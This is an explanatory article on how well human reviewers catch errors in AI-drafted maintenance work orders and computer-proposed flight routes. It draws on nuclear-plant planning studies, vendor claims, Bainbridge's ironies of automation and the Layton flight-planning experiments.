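# Whether human reviewers can catch errors in AI-generated plans and work orders

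## What reviewing a plan involves, and how success is measured

A maintenance work order authorises a job on a piece of equipment and states the steps, parts, people, permits and timing. Planners have usually written work orders themselves, but several companies now sell software that writes the first draft. A human reviewer then approves, corrects or rejects the draft before anyone starts work. Software also increasingly drafts flight routes, radiotherapy plans and changes to computer programs for people to review. All of these are plans, meaning sets of steps, resources and values that people or machines carry out later. How well this arrangement works depends on how many of the errors in the drafts the reviewer catches.

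Oracle's *AI Agent*, a set of release notes for a work-order builder, gives the example of a typed request for a corrective, emergency job of priority 1 on an asset called Pump A1. The agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software) turns the request into a record with a description, a priority and a planned start date, and it can attach the job's operations, or steps. It cannot add or change material transactions, so the parts have to come from a stored template or a person. Other products fill in more. In IBM's *Maximo Agentic Solution*, one agent works out the materials from the job description and checks the stock, and another shifts the date if the weather is bad. SAP's *Increase maintenance planner productivity by 40%* advertises a simpler method, in which the software finds past orders that solved a similar problem and the planner copies one.

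Someone then has to approve the order for Pump A1. Innovapptive sells a comparable assistant, and its manual page *Review AI-Suggested Details* tells users to check the suggested equipment, location, description and priority before they save. The manual says the order then holds "reviewed values rather than unverified AI suggestions", but that is true only if the user checked each value against other information. A user who saves without checking produces the same record. Neither Oracle nor Innovapptive reports how many faulty drafts its customers catch.

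### What the reviewer of a plan cannot see

*Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024) maps how jobs are planned at American nuclear plants. The planner looks up similar past jobs, gathers technical information, writes the instructions and adds lessons from earlier work. If the equipment has to be isolated, the planner requests a clearance order. Fire, industrial-safety and radiological controls follow, along with a walkdown, which is a visit to the work site. The planner also checks that the workers have the right training and reserves the parts before the package goes to review and approval. Much of what a planner knows about a job comes from doing these things, whereas a reviewer who receives a finished draft has the text but has not visited the site.

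Someone reviewing a plan or work order has to imagine the job from the page, because the work has not been done yet. By contrast, an inspector can examine a finished weld, and a crew can run a rebuilt pump to see whether it leaks.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. Suppose the draft for Pump A1 lists nine correct steps but leaves out a tenth, which is to drain the casing before opening it. Nothing on the page looks wrong, so to notice the gap the reviewer needs their own list of steps, from memory or from another document. Making that list means redoing part of the planning.

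The outcome of a job also doesn't reliably show whether the plan was sound, so reviewers get noisy feedback on their decisions, and often none. An experienced crew may drain the casing without being told to, and the repair then succeeds even though the plan left out that step. A sound plan can also go badly because the crew finds a cracked shaft once the pump is open. Planners call this discovery work. *Smart Planning Support for Nuclear Power Plant Work Planners*, from Idaho National Laboratory, describes software that estimates how likely discovery work is and suggests a contingency package.

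### Three kinds of error

Plan errors differ in what a reviewer needs to detect them. The classification below is meant to make very different kinds of review comparable, and it does not come from the literature.

A careful reader who knows the trade can find some errors by reading only the plan. For example, a work order for Pump A1 might list opening the casing as step 3 and isolating the pump as step 5, or it might give a finish date earlier than the start date.

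**Some errors are visible only when the reviewer checks a document or record.** For example, an order may name a seal that fits a different model of pump. The line reads well, and only the parts list shows that it is wrong. Al Rashdan and colleagues give a real example of how such errors arise. They asked a language model to complete the last words of invented fault reports, and where the original had "Backup Power Supply system", the model wrote "Backup Emergency Generator System". Both phrases are good English, but as Al Rashdan and colleagues point out, the second could refer to a different piece of equipment.

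This sort of check can only be as reliable as the record it uses. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, built an agent that recommends work orders for chillers (large cooling machines) from past orders and alerts. The existing orders had no proper labels, and their free-text descriptions were full of jargon and sometimes incomplete. A reviewer who relies on the same incomplete history as the software can make the same mistake and approve a wrong recommendation.

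**Some errors are visible only to someone who knows the site or the situation.** The order calls for isolating Pump A1 with a valve that shuts off the flow according to the drawing, but the older mechanics know that the valve has not closed fully for years. This is called tacit knowledge, which experienced people have about a job or site but have not written down and often cannot fully state.

Some of the context a reviewer needs is missing because staff assume the reader already has it, Al Rashdan and colleagues note. In their illustration, a report that begins as "Valve packing is leaking" is expanded to include the valve's number, the drip rate, the risk of corrosion to nearby piping and a puddle of contaminated water on the floor. As the details are added, a text classifier's answer on whether the fault matters for quality changes. A reviewer with only the first four words would have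 had little information to work with. Al Rashdan and colleagues also tried to predict from the text of about 78,000 fault reports how long each would take to close, and the text explained on average a third of the variation. They attribute the limited accuracy to missing background, since one fault takes weeks and a similar one takes years for reasons nobody wrote in the report.

An error can move from one kind to another. Once a mechanic records the faulty valve, any reviewer with access to the record can find the error, and perhaps a program can too.

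### Counting what gets through

Four quantities describe a review. *N* is the number of plans. The error rate of the drafts, *b*, is the share of plans that are faulty when they reach the reviewer. The detection rate, or sensitivity, *d*, is the share of faulty plans that the reviewer flags. Specificity, *s*, is the share of correct plans that the reviewer does not flag.

The detection rate means little without the specificity. Al Rashdan and colleagues had 879,485 fault reports from five utilities, which had marked 161,941 of them as adverse to quality. A rule that flags every report has a detection rate of 100% but a specificity of zero. Their best classifier caught 82.7% of the adverse reports and did not flag about 96% of the others. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers, so a reviewer who sends back every plan is no more useful than the rule that flags every report.

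An error that passes review and reaches execution is an escaped error. If each faulty plan counts once, and every flag on a faulty plan leads to a proper repair, then

escaped errors = *N* × *b* × (1 − *d*)

false alarms = *N* × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *s*)

Suppose a plant issues 1,000 plans a year. People write them, 10% are faulty, and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty ones, so 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 30 faulty plans get through. The plant then buys software whose drafts are faulty only 2% of the time. The reviewers grow less attentive and their catch rate falls to 40%, but the number of faulty plans that get through also falls, to 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 12.

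The change reduces escaped errors as long as the new *b* × (1 − *d*) is smaller than the old one, which is 0.03 in the example. If 5% of the new drafts are faulty, reviewers must catch 40% of the errors to break even, and the plant is worse off than before if they catch fewer. If 2% are faulty, the plant is better off at any detection rate, because even if reviewers caught nothing, 20 errors would escape instead of 30. Whether poor review can cancel the benefit of better drafts therefore depends heavily on the error rate of the drafts, which is independent of the reviewer.

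Better drafts also make reviewers' flags less likely to be right. Suppose specificity stays at 90%. Under the old arrangement, reviewers flag 70 faulty plans and 90 correct ones, so a little under half of their flags are right. Under the new one, they flag 8 faulty plans and 98 correct ones, so more than nine flags in ten are wrong. That gives reviewers a fairly good reason to stop objecting, which would lower the detection rate further.

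A count of errors does not measure their severity. The 30 may have been wrong labour codes, and one of the 12 may involve a live cable. If the average escaped error does more than two and a half times as much harm in the new arrangement as in the old, total harm has gone up. This could well happen, because software is unlikely to remove all kinds of error equally. The table below splits the same invented example by kind of error and assumes that the reviewers' ability on each kind stays the same.

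| Where the error is visible | Share caught | Faulty plans, old | Escaped, old | Faulty plans, new | Escaped, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the plan itself | 90% | 60 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Against a document or record | 50% | 30 | 15 | 5 | 2.5 |
| To someone who knows the site | 10% | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| All kinds | 70% old, 40% new | 100 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

The overall detection rate falls from 70% to 40% because the software has removed the errors that were easy to catch, although no reviewer has become any worse. A fall in detection after software arrives is therefore not in itself evidence of careless reviewers. Nine errors that only site knowledge could reveal escape each year, so the whole drop in escaped errors comes from other kinds of error, and it does not show that the dangerous ones have become rarer.

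A plant could not learn any of this from its own records, which show only how many faulty plans reviewers flagged, 70 in the old year and 8 in the new. Those 8 could be 40% of 20 faulty drafts, or 10% of 80, in which case reviewers missed 72. To tell which, someone has to know how many drafts were faulty. One way to find out is to add errors deliberately (researchers call these seeded errors), and another is to have a more thorough second check. Few fields have done either with real plans, though researchers have measured detection among the physicists who check radiotherapy plans.

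### Why detection might fall

In the table, the reviewers' ability stayed fixed, but there are several reasons to think it would not in practice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it left out, because a machine produced it. Missing what was left out matters most for plans, because a reviewer who just ticks off the nine steps for Pump A1 can miss a step that should be there but isn't. Over-reliance is accepting the output when it is wrong, and it shows up as escaped errors. Under-reliance is rejecting or altering the output when it is right, and it shows up as false alarms or as new errors that the reviewer introduces. Deskilling, which happens more slowly, is the loss of a skill through lack of practice.

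The best-known argument that automation itself causes these problems is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed the control rooms of process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when something abnormal happens. Taking over requires a thorough knowledge of the process, which people acquire only by acting and seeing the results, and recall easily only if they use it often. Automation removes the routine work through which operators learned the process and kept that knowledge fresh, so they face the hardest cases with less practice than before.

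The damage may take years to appear. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The power industry has a similar worry today. In POWER's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes*, Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric estimates that about 40% of plant operators will retire by the end of the decade and take their knowledge of the equipment with them. His company sells automation, and he proposes AI as part of the solution.

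Bainbridge thought that monitoring a machine was no easier than taking over from it. Even a motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also called it "an impossible task" for a human to judge a computer's decisions when the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

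Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to plans. Her operator watches a running process and may have seconds to act. The reviewer of a work order has a document, can look things up, and gets a new one each time, so the half-hour limit does not apply directly. A person could also have written the work order, so reviewing it is less of an "impossible task" than checking a program that weighs thousands of possible flight routes. Her argument about knowledge applies much better. A planner who no longer walks down jobs or hunts for parts stops learning what reveals site-dependent errors, which are the errors that better drafts did not reduce in the table. Bainbridge did not measure detection rates for plans, so applying her argument to them is an inference from related work. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) examines case studies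 from three fields to find where her ironies persist. Direct measurements of skill loss are a separate body of evidence.

Bainbridge also warns about the obvious remedy of having the reviewer work out the plan independently and then compare. She cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. A reviewer who plans every job afresh would be well placed to notice the missing tenth step for Pump A1, but the plant would pay for the planning twice. For control rooms, Bainbridge suggests a compromise in which operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impossible. She adds that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

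## Maintenance work orders in power plants and factories

A work order is easiest to follow from start to finish in a nuclear plant, where written procedures govern almost every step. Al Rashdan and colleagues divide the process into more than 130 decisions and actions, and use experts' estimates of how long each takes and how often it comes up. These estimates are not measurements, and plants differ. The evidence here on how well reviewers catch errors is indirect, because none of the sources gives the share of errors they catch. This includes the experts' estimates, the laboratory's software tests and one vendor's sales figures.

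### From request to closure

A job can start as a reported fault, as routine preventive maintenance, or as part of a project to modify the plant. Al Rashdan and colleagues assume about 7,500 orders a year for each reactor unit, of which 6,000 are preventive. Staff also write about 6,000 fault reports a year, and roughly one in five leads to an order. A screening committee decides how serious each fault is, what it affects and who should deal with it. Small, low-risk jobs such as tightening a nut go straight to a fix-it-now team and skip detailed planning.

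Staff then scope the order. They set its priority, work out whether the reactor can keep running during the job, and split off supporting tasks such as putting up scaffolding. A reviewer then checks about half of all orders to see whether the scope is clear. The reviewer finds one in five of those unclear, and each unclear order takes about half an hour to fix.

Planning is the most expensive phase, at over 42% of the total cost. The planner turns the order into a work package with the instructions, permits and documents that the crew will use. About three-quarters of packages start from an old one for a similar job, so the planner has to check whether the job, the equipment or the rules have changed since. Looking for engineering changes takes about 15 minutes per package and leads to an update in only 5% of cases, so planners may be tempted to skip it.

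When the package is complete, four people from the groups involved each spend about five minutes reviewing it. They approve 90% of packages unchanged, and for the other 10%, two people spend half an hour agreeing on changes. The planning before the review takes more than three hours on average. A five-minute review may be reasonable when reviewers know the planner and trust that the planner made the checks. It offers less protection if a program wrote the package and nobody made the checks.

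Schedulers then break the work into tasks for a given week and compare the hours needed with the people available. There are usually too few people, so schedulers use overtime or contractors, or remove work from that week's schedule. They freeze the schedule and hold a meeting to confirm it. On the day of the job, operators isolate the equipment if necessary, and the mechanics collect parts and tools and check in with operations before they start. A supervisor approves the finished job. When the work order is closed, the crew's notes go into the record, where the next planner may find them.

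### Which parts software drafts

Commercial products already fill in much of a work order. *AI Auto Work-Order Generation for Power Plant CMMS* (Quinn, 2026) describes one from the software company OxMaint. (A CMMS, or computerised maintenance management system, is the database that holds a plant's work orders.) In Quinn's example, a complete order is ready four seconds after monitoring software detects a fault in a fan bearing. The order gives a fault code, a severity score, a recommended inspection, the bearing's part number, the skill required, six hours of labour for two technicians, and the name of the mechanic in charge.

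Al Rashdan and colleagues propose similar drafting for nuclear plants. Most of the drafting would reuse past work, as the table shows. The times in the table are their estimates of how long people spend now.

| Part of the order | Time a person spends now | What the software would draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | About 3 minutes per order | Past orders and the priorities staff gave them |
| Job steps | An hour, if there is no old package to copy | Past packages and procedures |
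| Parts | 20 minutes per package | Parts lists in past packages |
| Labour and duration | About 3 minutes per order | Past orders and how long they took |
| Weekly schedule | 5 minutes to create each task | Past orders and their scheduled tasks |

A draft made this way is likely to be good when the job is the same as last time. When something has changed, the software will tend to repeat the old answer, worded just as confidently. Some of the work doesn't need AI. For example, a database query can check whether every scheduled task has people assigned to it.

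### What the nuclear tests measured

Al Rashdan and colleagues tested parts of this work separately. Most of their tests compared the software's answers with labels people had already assigned, so they did not measure how often a reviewer would notice the software's errors.

Sorting fault reports by seriousness is the most developed part of this work, and one utility already uses the laboratory's software in screening. The software did well at separating ordinary safety-related faults from the rest, but the most serious faults are so rare that it had little to learn from. Five utilities had put only 112 of 839,092 reports in that category. The best method found 34 of them and raised 36 false alarms, which would leave people to find the other 78. A simpler method found 33 and raised 3,974 false alarms. The researchers had set both methods to find about 30% of the most serious faults so that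 the false alarms would be comparable. A more sensitive setting would have found more of these faults but also raised more false alarms.

In another test, the reference answers came from one specialist, who labelled 100 short entries from operators' logs according to whether each described a shutdown, a startup or an equipment failure. The researchers scored the software with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its flags that are right. A language model and a program that looks for related keywords both averaged about 75%, against a baseline of 67%. Some disagreements were arguable. For example, the language model counted a tripped circuit breaker as a failure, but the specialist did not. Al Rashdan and colleagues concede that the right answer is "very subjective".

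Giving a language model the industry's written definitions of equipment and failure did not improve its score, which went from 76.3% to 75.7%, a negligible difference on 100 entries. Such definitions should help a model as a rulebook helps a human reviewer, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a program will check work packages against procedures.

Two programs sorted about 1,650 work procedures by whether they involved a fire risk, with no human answers to compare against. Neither program flagged 1,573 of the procedures, and both flagged only 27 of the other 82. Al Rashdan and colleagues report "great agreement", which is true only of the procedures that neither program flagged. One procedure that only the language model flagged involved digging trenches near gas lines, a real fire risk, though its text contained none of the usual fire vocabulary.

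The researchers judged the written drafts by reading them and did not score them. For a circuit-breaker inspection, a model with access to the utility's own procedures included the warning that careless handling could tip the breaker over. A model without access wrote fluent but generic advice. Another model, interpreting an industry guideline in which URI stands for Unreliability Index, expanded the letters as "Unavailability Reporting and Investigation", even though its instructions told it not to make assumptions. A reviewer without the guideline would have little reason to doubt the phrase.

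The software's first attempt at estimating time had low accuracy, but its estimates improved when the researchers added fields such as the priority and the operators' notes to the text of a fault report. The estimates then explained about half of the variation in closing time, up from a third. The researchers also cite earlier work in which software predicted better than people, though neither did well. A planner who overrides the software's estimate may therefore be making it worse.

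These were mostly small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would very likely score higher. But they would still be scored against inconsistent reference answers. Utilities label similar faults differently, and one utility's labels became harder to predict from one period to the next, possibly because its practice had changed. Software that matched such labels perfectly would reproduce a plant's labeling habits, including its mistakes.

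Idaho National Laboratory's *Enabling Work Reduction Opportunities through Digital Modernization* (2024) describes a pilot at one nuclear plant in which a chatbot drafts equipment evaluation reports, which engineers write after an operator reports a problem. A vendor trained the chatbot on the plant's completed work orders, procedures, manuals and earlier reports. Experienced engineers and operators validate each draft. Idaho National Laboratory calls the drafts technically accurate but gives no figures. Its questions for future research include how to tell whether a draft is right and how much extra time an error adds.

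None of these tests measured how many errors a reviewer found in a draft. That matters because the projected savings depend partly on doing without reviewers. Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that AI could save up to 99.1% of the cost of planning, or $7.72 million per reactor unit per year. They get this figure by treating nearly every step that software could help with as fully automatic. The largest item is the review and approval of work packages, at $867,000. In their scheme, a program would compare each package with the relevant policies and answer yes or no. They present the saving as a maximum and say the tools for writing and reviewing documents are not ready. A plant that kept its four reviewers would still pay most of the review cost, and might want them to spend more than five minutes reviewing.

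### What planners know that the records leave out

Much of what a planner knows is how the plant differs from its records. The records may list a pump as available when the operators know it runs hot after an hour. A drawing may show clear floor beside a tank where someone has since put a cabinet. People make small modifications during a night shift and forget to report them. An experienced planner has learned to allow for these differences, often by getting a plan wrong.

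Planners usually find such differences by visiting the site, which is called a walkdown. Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that planners update about one package in five after a walkdown, and they accept that software cannot do this step. If the estimate is roughly right, a substantial minority of drafts would contain errors or omissions that a person could see only at the equipment. Sometimes planners cannot do a walkdown because the area is closed while the plant is running.

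Plants also record only some of their crews' abilities. They keep lists of training and qualifications, so software can match a crew to a job. The lists are unlikely to show which mechanic has done this job before, or which two people work badly together. At the nuclear plants, the planner assigns only a crew, and the supervisor chooses the individuals when the work is due. The reviewer therefore approves the labour estimate before anyone knows who will do the job.

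Planners also learn which records to distrust. The nuclear fault reports include entries that consist of "cancel cancel cancel" or random typing, and a move between computer systems broke some words into fragments. Al Rashdan, Tylecote and colleagues (2024), in *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants*, discussed these problems with a large North American utility. Information about a single job may be spread over order records, technicians' notes and equipment manuals, and several of the older computer systems do not exchange data well. Random typing is easy to recognize as useless, but a planner needs local experience to know that one shift always enters a standard repair time, or that a certain phrase is how this plant describes a serious leak.

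Planners also learn from experience which orders need a closer look. For most orders, it is obvious whether the job could affect the reactor's containment, but Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that about one in ten needs an hour of research. The average is six minutes per order, but a reviewer who spent six minutes on every order would spend too long on most of them and far too little on those that need research.

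Safety researchers often distinguish work as written from work as done. If an order calls for one mechanic and the job needs two, the crew will probably fetch a second and finish the job. The correction reaches the next order only if someone writes it down when the order is closed and a planner reads it. Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that workers' feedback changes about one work package in five. Software that learns from old packages learns the work as written, without the corrections that crews made but never reported.

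Al Rashdan and colleagues leave some decisions to people. One is choosing temporary measures to reduce the risk until a repair is possible, which they say depends on broad staff experience. Another is judging the combined risk of all the jobs in one week, since several individually safe jobs may together leave too little margin. They consider this judgment too risky and complicated to automate.

### Five errors in one order

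In an invented example, software drafts an order on Friday to replace the seal on Pump A1, based on the last three seal replacements, and schedules the job for Tuesday. The draft contains five errors. Under it, the crew is to isolate and drain the pump, heat the coupling and pull it off, and lift out the rotating parts with the overhead hoist. They then fit the new seal, reassemble the pump, run it for ten minutes and check the shaft alignment.

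| Error | What the reviewer must know | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment check comes after the test run | A misaligned shaft can ruin a new seal as soon as the pump runs | In the order, for anyone who knows pumps |
| There is no hot-work permit | The site requires one for heating a coupling | In the permit procedure |
| The order lists the old type of seal | Engineers changed the seal material last year | In the engineering change records |
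| The hoist cannot reach the pump | Contractors ran a new pipe across the bay, and the drawing does not show it | At the pump |
| The job is on Tuesday | The standby pump has been overheating since Saturday, so Pump A1 must stay in service | From the operators on shift |

A careful mechanic would probably notice the alignment check while reading the order. The missing permit is harder to catch because the reviewer has to connect the word "heat" with a rule requiring a permit.

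A reviewer might miss an outdated seal in an AI-generated work order even after a fairly thorough check. Comparing the draft with the last three orders would reassure the reviewer because all four list the same seal, but the software copied it from those orders. Only a search of the engineering changes would show that the seal is outdated, and for most orders that search finds nothing.

A walkdown would reveal the pipe but not the overheating standby pump, which may be in another room. The draft's date was also right when the software wrote it on Friday and became wrong the next day, so a reviewer who approved it on Friday afternoon made no mistake. The last chance to stop the job is when the crew checks in with operations on Tuesday morning. If nobody mentions the standby pump then, the plant could lose both pumps, whereas the wrong hoist would only delay the crew by a morning.

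The example also shows that a detection rate depends on whether one counts faulty orders or individual errors. Suppose the reviewer notices the missing permit and sends the order back. The reviewer has caught 100% of the faulty orders, since there was only one, but only one of its five errors. If the planner adds the permit and the reviewer then checks only the permit, the order is approved with the other four errors, and the approval looks more credible because the order has already been corrected once.

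### What a 96% acceptance rate means

Quinn says that planners who used to spend about 10 minutes typing each alert into the maintenance database now approve finished orders in batches, at 30 seconds each, and accept 96% of them. These figures are weak evidence of successful review because they come from marketing material that invites readers to a sales demonstration, does not name a plant where anyone measured them, and gives no sample size or method.

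Even if both times are accurate, they are for different tasks. The 10 minutes was spent writing an order, which included looking up the equipment, choosing a fault code, attaching evidence and drafting a recommendation. A planner doing that has some chance of noticing that the part is wrong or that the fan had the same repair last month. The sample order for the fan bearing has about a dozen fields, so a 30-second review allows two or three seconds for each. That is enough time to read the order, but not to open a parts list or call the control room.

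The sample order shows no isolation steps or permits either. They may come from another system, but nothing would prompt a planner who reads only the fields on the screen to ask about them.

Some orders may reach the crew without review. By default, drafts with a confidence score below 75% go to a review queue, and the rest go straight to the plant's main queue. The fan order scored 88%, and in Quinn's account it reaches a mechanic's phone four seconds after the alarm. Quinn does not explain how the software calculates the score. If it mainly reflects confidence in the fault diagnosis, it doesn't show whether the parts, labour or timing are right.

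The 96% itself cannot show whether the drafts were accurate or whether the planners caught the errors. An acceptance rate is the share of drafts that reviewers do not flag. With *b* as the error rate of the drafts, *d* as the detection rate and *s* as the specificity,

acceptance rate = *b* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*) × *s*

Here *b* × (1 − *d*) is the share of orders with errors that reviewers missed, and (1 − *b*) × *s* is the share they correctly approved. The acceptance rate is the sum of the two, so very different situations can produce the same 96%. In each row of this invented table, planners receive 1,000 orders and accept 960.

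| Situation | Faulty orders | Caught | False alarms | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, excellent review | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect drafts, fussy review | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Poor drafts, weak review | 200 | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Worse drafts, flags at random | 300 | 12 | 28 | 288 |

The acceptance rate rises when drafts improve, but also when planners read them less carefully. Quinn says that acceptance passes 96% after 60 days of tuning, during which each rejection feeds back into the software. The software gets no signal when a planner overlooks an error, so the errors that remain after 60 days may be mostly ones that planners cannot see. By then, planners may also have got used to approving drafts.

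The 96% acceptance rate suggests that planners find the draft orders usable, and the product would save little time if they rejected most of them. But Quinn does not say whether the rate includes orders that planners had to edit first, which would make a large difference to how usable the drafts appear. The 90% approval rate for nuclear work packages is also an acceptance rate, but for packages that people wrote, and comparing the two figures does not show that the software writes better orders.

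A plant could estimate the detection rate by thoroughly rechecking some accepted orders. Suppose planners accept 960 orders and flag 40, 30 of them correctly. The plant then picks 100 of the accepted orders at random and has someone replan each job from scratch, with a walkdown wherever possible. If 10 of the 100 are faulty, about 96 of the 960 accepted orders are faulty, and the planners caught 30 of about 126 faulty orders, or 24%. Software can count acceptances automatically, but replanning 100 jobs would take more than 300 hours at the rate nuclear planners work.

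## Pilots and dispatchers who were shown a poor flight plan

None of the maintenance sources reports how many bad drafts reviewers let through. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) measured this for flight routes in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They gave 30 airline pilots a computer aid for rerouting an aircraft already in the air, and on one flight the aid proposed a poor route.

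Crews change routes because of weather, traffic, mechanical faults or a sick passenger. A route is a chain of navigation points joined by fixed paths called jet routes. Whoever plans the change has to weigh storms, turbulence and wind against fuel and arrival time.

The aid, called the Flight Planning Testbed, ran on a Macintosh with two screens. One showed a map with up to four routes and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the altitude and turbulence on each leg, and the fuel and time each route would take. Layton and colleagues built three versions and randomly assigned ten pilots to each. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on successive navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel, times and best altitudes. The request version added a tool that let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest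 route within them. The automatic version had both tools, and the computer also put a proposed route on the map at the start. The researchers told these pilots they could accept the proposal, keep the original route or make their own.

The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines. Each trained for about an hour and a half, then worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud.

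### One bad suggestion among four

The researchers chose the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio because the software would handle it badly. Thunderstorms covered a wide area, and some were too tall to fly over. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. The storms could have grown and merged, since summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable. A western route was better, and the software would propose it if the pilot accepted light turbulence and rain.

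One of the ten pilots who used the sketching version chose the eastern route, compared with three of ten with the request version and four of ten with the automatic version. Smith, McCoy and colleagues reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but it compares only four pilots with one.

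| Pilots out of ten who | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| took the computer's reasonable route (Portland flight) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| went north, the efficient side (Oakland flight) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| took the poor eastern route (Cheyenne flight) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| worked out routes in more than one direction (Cheyenne flight) | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The sketching pilots never saw the computer's routes, so in their column the table counts those who arrived at the same route themselves.

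On the three flights where the computer's proposal was acceptable, 9, 10 and 7 of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose what it suggested, or 26 out of 30 choices. On the Cheyenne flight, where the proposal was poor, only 4 did. In the terms used for work orders, that is a detection rate of 60% on a single faulty plan, with a specificity of about 87%.

The specificity is only a rough estimate, because a rejected proposal was not always a false alarm. On the flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the northern route past a storm was slightly shorter, but the storm was drifting north-east and pilots normally pass on the upwind side. Going south took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. A third of all the pilots went south, and Layton and colleagues considered neither choice wrong.

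### Why pilots took the eastern route

The table rules out the simplest version of the idea that pilots took the eastern route because they accepted the proposal without thinking. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, a larger share than in either of the other groups. They didn't open noticeably fewer weather displays than the other groups, and all 30 pilots looked at the radar.

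The recordings show that several pilots with the automatic version saw the eastern route, produced a western one for comparison and opened the turbulence display. It showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the western route, so they rejected that route and took the eastern one, the only candidate left. They showed no sign of having considered what would happen if the storms beside it moved. One of them had compared the eastern route with the original on fuel, time and turbulence before he looked at the weather map.

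Another pilot, who had the request version, found the same turbulence on a western route he had drawn. He kept the route and raised the altitude of the affected leg. The pilots who gave up on a western route had judged it strictly on one criterion without applying a comparable test to the route already on the screen.

Pilots can make this mistake without a computer's proposal. One pilot who sketched his own route chose it one leg at a time, avoided a nearby storm and ended up on the poor eastern route. Afterwards, both he and the pilot who had begun by comparing fuel and time said that the western route was clearly preferable. They evidently knew enough to recognise the better plan but didn't use that knowledge when they chose.

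The flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, shows more clearly that a finished route can change how people judge the weather. Every pilot went north of the storm, and all the routes were reasonable. The sketching pilots had to choose the next leg at a point close to the storm, so they zoomed in, saw how near the shorter leg would pass and wondered whether the forecast might be wrong. Six of the ten took a wider path. Most pilots who had a computer route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine, and accepted it. All ten sketching pilots displayed the jet routes, as did nine with the request version, but only five of the ten with the automatic version did.

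Layton and colleagues therefore object to explaining the results by over-reliance. They call that label "rather shallow", and it doesn't tell a designer what to change. In their account, drawing the leg made pilots think about the storm, while pilots who were given a finished route had nothing to prompt them to. The same could easily happen with a work order. A planner who has to choose the lifting gear for Pump A1 must consider whether the hoist reaches the pump, but a reviewer who reads "overhead hoist" can go on to the next line without considering it. The researchers had made a similar mistake. They had made the general prediction that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not noticed that it applied to the Portland flight.

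### The cost of planning without suggestions

Pilots who drew their own routes made different mistakes. On the flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten sketching pilots went south, into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map. Seven of the ten pilots with the request version hadn't either, but the computer's route lay to the north, where the wind was favourable. On the Cheyenne flight, one sketching pilot went round the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the better western route.

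As with drafted work orders, whether the suggestions are worth using depends on how often they are poor and how much harm follows. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 route changes resemble the Cheyenne flight. At the rates in the experiment, pilots with the automatic version would choose the poor route four times, and sketching pilots would choose it once. The suggestions would therefore add three poor routes, but they would save fuel on many of the other 990 changes. An airline would probably reject the suggestions if those three routes passed between severe storms, and accept them if the only harm was a late arrival.

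Human-factors researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect. In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) define it to mean that a higher degree of automation improves performance when the automation works and degrades it more when the automation fails. They are replying to critics who doubt that the effect holds in complex real-world settings.

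### Dispatchers, who plan flights for a living

Pilots change routes, but planning is only part of their work. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Dispatchers in the United States hold a federal certificate, plan flights before departure, monitor them on the way, and share responsibility for them with the pilot in command (Kim, 2018, *Who is the Dispatcher*). If expertise in planning protects people from a poor suggestion, it should protect dispatchers.

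*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) drew on 57 pilots and dispatchers. It concluded that a computer's suggestion, if it comes early in a person's own work on a problem, can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives. This conclusion doesn't exempt dispatchers, but because it covers both groups together, it doesn't establish that they were as easily misled as pilots. The paper's summary gives no separate count of dispatchers who took the poor route.

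Layton and colleagues also found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and how much or what kind of flying they had done. All the pilots were professionals, so the experiment cannot show whether beginners would have done worse.

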